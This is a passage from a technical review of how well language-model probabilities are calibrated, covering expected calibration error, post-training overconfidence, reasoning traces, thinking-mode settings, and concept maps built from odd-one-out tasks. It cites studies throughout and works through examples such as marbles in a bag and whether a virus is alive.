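| 0.50–0.70 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 50 | 0.98 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The curve plots accuracy against average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would lie on the diagonal, and this one lies below it in every bin, so it is overconfident. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the curve to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

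$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right| = 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.08$$

This ECE is a rough estimate. The lowest bin has only 20 questions, so its accuracy has a standard error of 0.11, and a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. Because ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, chance gives even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that the result depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and that a model can get an ECE near zero by giving every answer the same confidence. In this example, 77 of the 100 answers are right, so a constant confidence of 0.77 would give an ECE of zero but would not show which 23 answers are wrong.

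For that reason, many studies also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, raising all the confidences without changing their order leaves it the same but can make calibration much worse.

### What calibration adds to a concept probe

A penguin is a bird, so 0.7 cannot be the correct probability that it is one. Calibration applies to a set of questions, and the same model can be well calibrated on one set and overconfident on another. If the set asks whether robins, bats, penguins and pterosaurs are birds, a good calibration curve shows that the model's 0.7 behaves like uncertainty about whether an animal is a bird.

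The curve also requires every question to have a right answer, but the questions that most interest people who study concepts, such as whether an olive is a fruit or a virus is alive, don't have one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish between uncertainty due to missing knowledge and uncertainty due to the question itself, such as when several answers are valid. They note that the usual calibration measures treat the two alike.

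Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say an olive is a fruit. One model gives "Yes" 0.60 and another gives it 0.99. If the researcher takes the majority answer as right and squares each model's distance from 1, the errors are 0.16 and 0.0001, and the second model looks far better. But as an account of how people use the word "fruit", the first is almost exactly right. Borderline items therefore need the human agreement rate as their standard, and a simple measure over *N* items is the average distance between the model's probability *pᵢ* and the share of people *hᵢ* who say yes:

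$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - h_i|$$

With 100 people, *hᵢ* has a standard error of about 0.05, so smaller distances could be sampling error. The rate also doesn't distinguish hesitation within each person from disagreement between two confident groups.

### The early results

An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering.

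Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results from Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the model each question with lettered options, ended the prompt with "Answer:", and read the probabilities of the letters. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples. They think it is crucial to show the model the options, which reduces competition between different wordings of the same answer.

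Replacing the last option with "none of the above" substantially lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A concept probe that offers "neither" or "it depends" could have the same problem.

Kadavath and colleagues then turned open questions into two-option ones. The model writes an answer, and the researcher asks it in a new prompt whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to A is called *P(True)*. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

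P(True) suits closed interfaces because it needs only the probabilities of two short options. But models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report later work in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, the base version of GPT-4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, so its probabilities for the four answer letters were off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. OpenAI never made the base version generally available, so almost no outside researcher could use the better-calibrated model.

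Calibration also differs a good deal among post-trained models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the United States medical licensing examination. It reports that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55 percent of the time.

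### Why post-training changes the probabilities

Suppose that the right answer is "Yes" in 70 percent of the contexts that a model cannot tell apart, and that the model gives "Yes" a probability *q*. Pre-training penalises a model by the surprisal of the token that actually came next, so the average penalty is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1 - q)$$

This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At *q* = 0.99 it is 1.39, because the rare "No" has become very expensive. Reinforcement learning, in its simplest form, gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

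$$R(q) = 0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

and it keeps rising until *q* = 1. A model trained only for this reward would answer "Yes" every time, even though it would still be wrong in 30 percent of cases.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops the pre-training half of this argument into a theory. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its own confidence could lower its average penalty. If answers held with 70 percent confidence were right only 60 percent of the time, lowering that confidence would be an easy way to reduce the penalty. They conjecture that pre-training makes these easy improvements whenever the model can anticipate, before its first word, how its answers will be distributed. The theory does not guarantee calibration after training on a reward.

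For a concept probe, it matters whether post-training has sharpened the probabilities or distorted them. *Sharpening* multiplies every log-odds by about the same number, as a lower temperature would, and a researcher can undo it by dividing by that number. Kadavath and colleagues found that a version of their model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. At that temperature, a two-option probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86. A closed interface doesn't have to support temperature changes, because a researcher who has the log-probabilities of both options can divide their difference by 2.5.

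Sharpening also doesn't change the order of items. In the two-by-two design for penguins and robins, a temperature of 2.5 would reduce the score of 4.9 to 1.96, and every other score would shrink in the same proportion. Comparisons within one model therefore still hold, but a difference in raw scores between two models may only show that one is sharper.

*Distortion* changes some answers more than others. For example, training on human preferences can make a model shift its confidence towards what the user seems to believe. Rescaling with a single temperature can't correct this shift, and a researcher who hints at the expected category will get a biased estimate.

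### What studies of newer models show

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 replies per question at temperature 1, used a program or another model to group the replies by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

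Three versions of Mistral 7B help to locate the cause. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies (*supervised fine-tuning*) were both better calibrated than a version that was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies (*direct preference optimisation*). This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty as pre-training and preference optimisation does not. The confidence was measured from sampled text, so the result also means that reading generated answers does not avoid the problem, since a model that has become too sure of an answer will write it too often.

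Further training can reverse the loss of calibration in some cases. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of a Qwen3 4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning lowered its average ECE to 0.034 across seven sets of questions. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making the model more accurate, but it didn't correct the underlying fault. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what is rewarded. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), the reward came from the model's own token-level confidence, and calibration improved on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

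Anyone with labelled questions can also correct the probabilities from outside the model. In one comparison, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) lowered the ECE from 21.8 to 4.1 percent by fitting a temperature on such questions. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) applied a different correction to closed models and brought GPT-4o's ECE to 4.8 percent or less on every dataset tested.

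The same work found that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7 percent of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7 percent. A correction that uses only this confidence score cannot distinguish between those answers. If the interface also returns the log-probabilities of the other options, the researcher may still be able to tell very high confidence from extremely high confidence.

Little calibration data is available for the newest closed models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Researchers who want to treat a current model's probability of 0.7 as a measure of uncertainty have to plot its calibration curve themselves.

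### Marbles in a bag

In most calibration studies, nobody knows what the probability for a single question should be. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that contain enough information to calculate it. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to supply the colour he draws. "Red" should get 99/197, or 50.2 percent, and "blue" 98/197, but GPT-4o gave "red" 99.7 percent.

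The researchers made about 165,000 marble problems by varying the wording, the numbers, the colours and their order. Another set used situations such as lightning striking one tree in a grove of spruce and cedar, and a third asked for a number drawn evenly from a range. They tested eight open models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, along with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the implied ones, which is 0 for a perfect match, and compared it with simple rules:

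| | Marbles | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: 70 percent on the larger number | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Rule: 100 percent on the larger number | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Yi 1.5 34B, instruction-tuned | 0.55 | 0.57 |

None of the 12 chat models came close to the 70 percent rule. In the situations, the GPT models were far from it partly because they gave less total probability to the permitted words.

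Some of the errors depended on which colours were named and in what order. GPT-4o mini often favoured the colour named first, while Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the one named second. With purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 combinations of numbers, but when white came first it tended to favour the colour with the larger number. The errors also correlated with how often the numbers appear in text.

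Instruction tuning generally raised the total probability of the permitted words, but it also concentrated that probability on one of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the total on the marbles rose from 0.38 to 0.80. Because the base models gave the permitted words so little probability, they are a poor baseline for judging calibration before tuning.

Lovering and colleagues told the chat models to match the numbers in the context. This weakens the objection that a chat model should give its best guess, and that "red" is a good guess when most of the marbles are red. If these models turn a stated 50.2 percent into near certainty, there is no reason to expect them to give a probability of 0.6 for a borderline concept on which English speakers split 60–40.

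### Confidence from text alone

Where an interface returns only text, a researcher can ask the model to state its confidence, as in "I am 80 percent sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Tian and colleagues (2023), among others, as evidence that this *stated confidence* is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities for instruction-tuned models. They also point out that it varies with the wording of the request, and that it depends both on whether the model has information about its own uncertainty and on whether it expresses that information accurately.

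In a direct comparison, however, token probabilities were slightly better calibrated than stated percentages. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports ECEs of 0.323 and 0.369, respectively, for the same prompt on trivia questions, both of which are poor. With other styles of prompt, the ECE of the token probabilities ranged from 0.238 to 0.398, so changing the prompt made more difference than changing the readout.

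The other text-only method is to sample several replies and see how far they agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, groups replies that mean the same thing and calculates

$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g$$

where *p_g* is the share of replies in group *g*. A higher value means that the replies differ more in meaning. Suppose ten differently worded replies to "What kind of animal is a penguin?" come to seven that mean "bird", two "seabird" and one "fish". Without grouping, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30. With three groups it is 0.80, and if "seabird" counts as "bird" it is 0.33. For trivia, such decisions are a nuisance. For a concept probe they are a serious difficulty, since the researcher has to decide which categories are the same before measuring whether the model treats them as the same.

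Chauhan compared two kinds of measures for spotting wrong answers, one based on agreement among five sampled replies and the other on token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of the best measure of each kind, with agreement first.

| Questions | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| HaluEval (built to provoke false answers) | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
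| PopQA (facts about named things) | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable questions) | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Before rounding, agreement measures and token probabilities each did better in six of the 12 comparisons, and the difference was below 0.03 in nine. Chauhan picked the best measure of each kind after seeing the results, which overstates how well both kinds perform. Semantic entropy was the best agreement measure only once, and P(True) was most often the best token-probability measure.

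These figures measure ranking, so they do not show which method is better calibrated. Neither method did much better than guessing on the unanswerable questions, where the models tended to give the same confident answer every time. The same might happen with a concept question that has no right answer, and ten identical replies with high probabilities would then be easy to mistake for knowledge.

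### When option probabilities are the better measure

Option probabilities are the best choice when a question has a few short answers, those answers hold most of the probability, and the model starts its reply with its choice, without reasoning first. Many chat models don't start with their choice. When these conditions hold, one request gives a finer-grained measurement than ten replies. If the researcher has an answer key for a few hundred similar items, fitting a temperature will often make the probabilities usable as measures of uncertainty. Better calibration in another model doesn't remove the need for this step, because calibration varies so much between models and sets of questions.

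When the options are fixed and log-probabilities are unavailable, the researcher can apply the same correction to the frequencies of sampled answers, which are just as overconfident. For open-ended answers, the samples need to be grouped. Stated confidence is easy to collect and worth recording, but a stated 70 percent should not be treated as a probability of 0.7, because Song and colleagues found no sign that models' answers to questions about language draw on their own probability distributions.

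A temperature fitted on items with right answers may not suit borderline items, which have none, and the marble example suggests that raw probabilities for these items will be too extreme. It is safer to test whether the model ranks the items in the same order as people do, for instance with a rank correlation between its log-odds and the human agreement rates, because sharpening does not affect that order.

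## Models that reason before they answer

Option probabilities work best when a model answers immediately, but reasoning models first write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*. They then compute the probability of an answer from the question and the trace. That probability can be close to 1 even when the model would give the opposite answer on its next run.

With *x* for the question, *r* for a trace and *a* for an answer, the model's overall probability of the answer is

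$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Here *P(r | x)* is the probability that the model writes a particular trace, and *P(a | x, r)* is the probability of the answer once that trace is in the context. A log-probability read at the answer token gives only *P(a | x, r)* for the one trace the model happened to write. There are far too many possible traces to sum over, so a researcher who wants *P(a | x)* has to estimate it by sampling traces.

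### Ten traces, two answers

Suppose a researcher asks a reasoning model whether a virus is alive. Seven traces in ten dwell on heredity and evolution and lead to "yes", and the other three dwell on the lack of a metabolism and lead to "no". At the end of each trace, the model gives the answer it has reached 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Its overall probability of "yes" is then

$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$$

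In any single run, one answer looks nearly certain. But in three runs out of ten, the researcher would read a probability of 0.01 for the answer that the model gives in most runs.

Averaging over traces gives the correct probability of an answer only if the probabilities are averaged, not the log-odds. If the log-odds of "yes" is 4.6 after seven of ten traces and −4.6 after the other three, the probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.01, and their average is 0.696, which corresponds to a log-odds of 0.83. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86.

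A researcher can estimate the 0.696 by counting answers or by averaging the probabilities at the end of each trace. Write *q* for the probability of "yes" after a trace and *p* for its average. The variance of a single counted answer splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first part comes from differences between traces, and the second from the draw of the answer token after each trace. Averaging the probabilities removes the second part, which is never negative, so averaging is always at least as precise as counting. In the virus example, however, the second part is only 0.0099, compared with 0.2017 for the first. With ten runs, the standard error is 0.146 for counting and 0.142 for averaging, so using the log-probabilities improves precision about as much as adding half a run.

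The gain would be much larger if the answer were still uncertain after the reasoning traces. If "yes" had a probability of 0.9 after half the traces and 0.5 after the other half, averaging ten probabilities would be as precise as counting more than 50 answers. When the traces make the answer nearly certain, the researcher loses very little if an interface does not provide log-probabilities during reasoning.

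### How a trace settles the answer

A reasoning trace usually states or implies a conclusion before the model reaches the answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this *implicit answer conditioning* in *The Cost of Reasoning* and say it makes the answer token easy to predict, whether or not the answer is right.

The tests used open models that answer questions about pictures. The table compares Qwen3-VL 8B answering directly, the same model told to reason step by step, and a version trained to reason. Each score shows how well a confidence measure ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. The first score in each cell uses the answer's probability as the confidence measure, and the second uses the agreement among ten sampled answers.

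| Questions | Direct answer | Told to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.26 | 0.12 / 0.22 |
| General knowledge | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.48 | 0.11 / 0.50 |
| Expert subjects | 0.45 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.46 |
| Mathematics | 0.43 / 0.35 | 0.22 / 0.68 | 0.01 / 0.77 |

With reasoning, the answer's probability became a worse guide on all four sets, while agreement between runs became a better one on every set except the pet breeds. The pet breed task is the closest to a concept probe, because the model only has to sort pictures into categories. Reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy on that task, and the probability of a direct answer was the best measure.

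To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 general-knowledge questions for which the trace mentioned the answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Since the answers did not change, these results are good evidence that the mentions had inflated the probabilities.

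Text-only models behave similarly. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave MMLU to seven models, including GPT-4o, and asked for either the answer's letter alone or at least three steps of reasoning first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven, with a larger increase when that option was wrong. GPT-4o's expected calibration error fell from 0.13 to 0.11, probably because the model also got more questions right. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o and from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B.

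Reasoning first also narrows the spread of ratings, which matters for measuring typicality. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o rated the quality of texts from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of its probability distribution over the nine ratings was about 0.8 points when it rated a text immediately and 0.3 when it explained itself first. The 0.3 figure comes from one greedily decoded explanation per text, so ratings sampled after many different explanations might vary more.

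The outcome can be fixed well before the end of the trace. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut traces short, let the model continue each fragment several times, and recorded whether it refused the request. After a fifth of the reasoning, the variation among continuations of the same fragment was already below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means an even split between refusing and complying. A 95-to-5 split on every fragment would give about 0.2. Some of these requests may have been so clear that the model needed no reasoning to decide.

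Token probabilities from earlier in the trace can still be useful. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured the uncertainty of each token across whole traces and found that the way it changed strongly predicted whether the final answer to a mathematics or logic problem was right. This method requires the trace's token probabilities, so it can't be used on a closed model that hides its reasoning.

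### The first token of a solution

When a model reasons through a problem in its reply, the first token belongs to *r* instead of *a*, and is typically a word such as "First" or "Let". That token's probability shows how the model tends to begin, which can have little to do with whether its answer is right. The clearest evidence comes from *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, which forced models to start their solutions to mathematics problems with less likely tokens.

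The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B assigned a probability of 0.995 to its top opening token and about 0.0000003 to the twentieth, yet it solved 96.66 percent of the problems when starting from the top token and 96.63 percent when starting from the twentieth. In the base version, the probabilities were less concentrated and the ranking was more informative, with 70.0 percent solved from the top token and 55.3 percent from the twentieth. Post-training therefore seems to have made the model strongly favor one opening, with almost no connection to success. The comparison cannot show which stage of post-training was responsible.

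Gemma is the extreme case. Qwen3.6 27B gave its top opening token a probability of 0.974. Its accuracy fell from 96.4 percent with the top token to 90.1 percent with the twentieth, a small drop given that the twentieth token was about 260,000 times less likely.

Different openings also led to different solutions. Even with the first token removed, the remaining text varied more in meaning when the researchers spread the openings evenly over the top 20 tokens than when they sampled normally. Different solutions to a mathematics problem can all reach the one right answer, but a borderline question such as the one about viruses has no such answer, and the opening might determine which considerations come up. Nobody seems to have tested this for concepts.

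### What remains when reasoning is off

Some models let developers switch reasoning off, so that the answer token, and sometimes its log-probability, is available immediately. Supporters see this as a way to recover the model's immediate associations, before reasoning can influence the answer. Opponents object that it measures the model in a configuration nobody uses.

In many open models, turning reasoning off changes only the prompt and leaves the parameters the same. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes how the software inserts an empty reasoning block after the question, so that the model goes straight to its answer. This supports the first view, because any associations that appear without reasoning must come from the same network that produces the reasoned answers.

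In the formula, however, the researcher then measures *P(a | x, r)* for an empty *r*. If the model almost never writes an empty trace on its own, that term contributes almost nothing to *P(a | x)*. The result can therefore be a poor estimate of what the model answers in normal use, even if it measures associations well.

OpenAI sets GPT-5.6 to medium reasoning by default, but it advises developers who already use the "none" setting to keep it as a baseline for speed, so it evidently expects some applications to run without reasoning. The objection that nobody uses models this way is therefore too strong, though it has more force for OpenAI's most capable models, which no longer offer the setting.

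Some evidence suggests that immediate associations differ from reasoned answers, but only for certain subjects. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a task modelled on tests of people's unintended associations. Turning reasoning on reduced social bias in some families of models but did not change other associations between words. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that a model arrives at the stereotyped response and then suppresses it while reasoning, but they did not examine the reasoning traces. If ordinary concepts behave like the non-social words in the task, reasoning may change the associations of "bird" much less than those of a social group.

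Switching reasoning off also does not reliably stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and counted replies that contained a visible step of inference outside the answer. It compared replies with reasoning switched off (or set to its minimum, for Gemini 3 Flash) to replies under the same setting plus an instruction to answer directly without reasoning.

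| Type of question | Visible inference, reasoning off | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

Accuracy on yes/no questions was about 85 percent with or without the instruction. On open-ended questions, the instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the models that could switch reasoning off completely, so at least some of the visible steps had helped those models answer correctly.

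Lei and colleagues found that the form of a question affected whether Qwen3 32B showed its reasoning, even when the content did not. They rewrote multiple-choice questions that had numerical answers. The model showed its reasoning in 87 percent of the original questions, 37 percent when it only had to check a proposed answer, and 90 percent when it had to produce the number itself. Yes/no questions therefore suit researchers who want immediate associations, but the replies still need to be checked for stray reasoning.

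Forcing the reply to begin with "The answer is" was less successful. In the four open models that allowed it, accuracy fell from 84 to 75 percent on yes/no questions and from 78 to 60 percent on multiple choice. Cappelletti and colleagues had found that a fixed opening raised Llama 3.1's accuracy, so the effect has to be checked for each model.

### How often reasoning changes the answer

The dispute would matter little if models gave the same answers with thinking mode on or off. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared the two settings on 100 moral scenarios, asking each model three times per setting and taking the majority verdict. The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties).

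| Model | Verdict changed | Named framework changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are probably chance, because the three replies within a single setting disagreed on up to seven scenarios. Claude's 33 tokens also hardly test extended reasoning, and Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little reasoning. Even so, the verdicts were fairly stable, while the models' stated reasons changed more often. This suggests that, in a concept probe, turning reasoning on or off may affect a yes/no classification less than the explanation for it.

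The five models agreed about equally well in both settings, at 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23 on the 21 scenarios that Madur picked because the models had disagreed on them without reasoning. However, the 95 percent interval for that change included zero, and scenarios picked for disagreement would likely show some increase on any second attempt.

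For borderline concepts, the distribution of answers matters more than the majority answer, and reasoning may do more harm in these cases. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested how well models predict how much people will disagree about an item, in 50 matched settings. Where people disagreed strongly, models trained to reason at length did significantly worse than ordinary chat models. But prompting the chat models to reason improved their predictions, so the harm may come more from the training than from the written reasoning steps.

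Reasoning can also make a model's answers less varied across runs. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), turning reasoning on made both tested models' research ideas less varied and less like those of human researchers. More samples cannot correct this, because *P(a | x)* itself has become narrower. If all ten runs with reasoning give the same answer to the virus question while people split 60–40, the researcher has to repeat the question with reasoning off to find out whether reasoning removed the variation or the model's answers were already uniform without it.

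## Whether the readout changes the concept map

Many questions about concepts involve many items at once, such as whether a model separates birds, fish and tools, and whether it places penguins at the edge of the bird category. Psychologists study these questions in people by building a *concept map*, which places similar items close together. Researchers have built many such maps for language models, nearly all from generated answers, but hardly anyone has checked whether log-probabilities would produce the same maps.

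### From behaviour to a map

Most concept maps start from one of three tasks. In an *odd-one-out* task, the participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which marks the remaining pair as the most similar. Some studies instead ask which of two options is closer to a third item. In a *rating* task, the participant gives each pair a similarity score, for example from 1 to 7. In a *property-listing* task, the participant writes down what is true of each item, and the researcher measures how much the lists overlap.

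Each task yields a *similarity matrix*, a table with one number for every pair of items. For odd-one-out choices, the number is the share of triplets containing the pair in which the participant picked the third item as the odd one out. For property lists, it is often the cosine, which for simple lists is the number of shared properties divided by the square root of the product of the lists' lengths. If penguins and robins each have four listed properties and share two, their similarity is 2/√16 = 0.5.

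The number of triplets grows quickly. A widely used collection of 1,854 everyday objects, called THINGS, allows 1.06 billion of them. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used 1.45 million human choices, less than 0.2 percent of the total, and filled in the rest by fitting a low-dimensional space. The method, known as SPoSE, gives each object *i* a list of non-negative weights *xᵢ* and assumes that people choose *i* and *j* as the most similar pair with probability

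$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j)}{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j) + \exp(x_i \cdot x_k) + \exp(x_j \cdot x_k)}$$

It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while pushing most weights towards zero. The remaining dimensions are often easy to name, for example as "animal-related".

Researchers usually compare two maps of the same items by correlating their similarity matrices entry by entry, a method called *representational similarity analysis*. Another method, *Procrustes analysis*, rotates and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible. Agreement on single items does not guarantee agreement on the map. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models agreed fairly well with people about individual sentences, but the correlations between their similarity matrices were substantially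 lower.

### One triplet, two readouts

Suppose a researcher asks two models which of penguin, robin and trout is the odd one out. These invented probabilities are for the three possible answers:

| Odd one out | Most similar pair | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Penguin and robin | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Robin | Penguin and trout | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Penguin | Robin and trout | 0.05 | 0.01 |

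With greedy decoding, both models answer "trout". The option probabilities also show that Model 1 gives substantial probability to grouping the two swimmers, penguin and trout, while Model 2 gives it almost none. Under the SPoSE formula, the log-odds of two answers equals the difference between two similarities, and a generated answer gives only the sign of that difference. The probabilities also give its size. Penguin and robin are more similar than penguin and trout by ln(0.60/0.35) = 0.54 in Model 1 and by 4.58 in Model 2.

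A map combines many triplets, which restores some of the lost detail. Here is how often each model would keep penguin and trout together when the third item changes:

| Third item | Model 1 | Model 2 | Greedy answer keeps the pair, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.35 | 0.01 | No |
| Eagle | 0.40 | 0.01 | No |
| Lizard | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Hammer | 0.98 | 0.98 | Yes |
| **Average similarity** | **0.57** | **0.39** | **0.50** |

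Greedy answers give the pair a similarity of 0.50 in both models, although the probabilities differ. With more third items, the greedy maps might differ too, but only if the two models choose differently on some of those items.

Repeated sampling at temperature 1 would eventually recover the 0.57 and the 0.39, as long as the reply contains only the choice. A lasting difference between a text map and a probability map therefore has to come from greedy decoding, replies that begin with something other than the choice, or reasoning before the choice.

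Probabilities also require fewer triplets than generated answers. Forty-eight objects form 1,128 pairs, and each triplet gives two independent differences between similarities. If the SPoSE formula held exactly and the interface added no noise, 564 well-chosen triplets out of the 17,296 possible would fix every similarity up to an additive constant. Real models will not fit the formula exactly. They also favour certain letters and positions, so the researcher should run each triplet in all six orders.

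### Whether different tasks give the same map

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used all three tasks to map 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. For the human maps, Dutch-speaking students in Belgium listed properties, and American online workers judged triplets and rated pairs. The human maps matched closely despite the differences in language, task and decade. The squared Procrustes correlation, the share of variation in one map's distances that another map accounts for, was 0.96 between property lists and triplets, 0.84 between lists and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings.

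GPT-3 was given the same tasks, and only its generated text was used. For the property lists, GPT-3 described each concept five times, which produced 580 distinct properties. It then answered Yes or No for every combination of concept and property. The table shows the share of variation in each human map that GPT-3's maps accounted for.

| GPT-3's task | Human property lists | Human triplets | Human ratings |
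|---|---|---|---|
| Property lists, checked by Yes/No | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's maps also agreed less with one another than the human maps did. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a language model may have no stable conceptual "core" and may organise its concepts differently for each task.

Their numbers also fit a narrower conclusion, that the models may simply have used the rating scale badly, because most of the disagreement involves the ratings. The maps from GPT-3's checked property lists and triplets shared 72 percent of their variation, as much as the least similar pair of human maps. Its ratings map shared less than half of its variation with either. An open model, FLAN-T5 XXL, also failed to separate living things from tools when it rated pairs.

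But ratings can also be the stronger task. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts and found that their ratings matched human data better than the properties they listed, which had a correlation of at most 0.37 with human data. Since switching tasks can make the map either better or worse, a study that compares readouts must use the same task for each.

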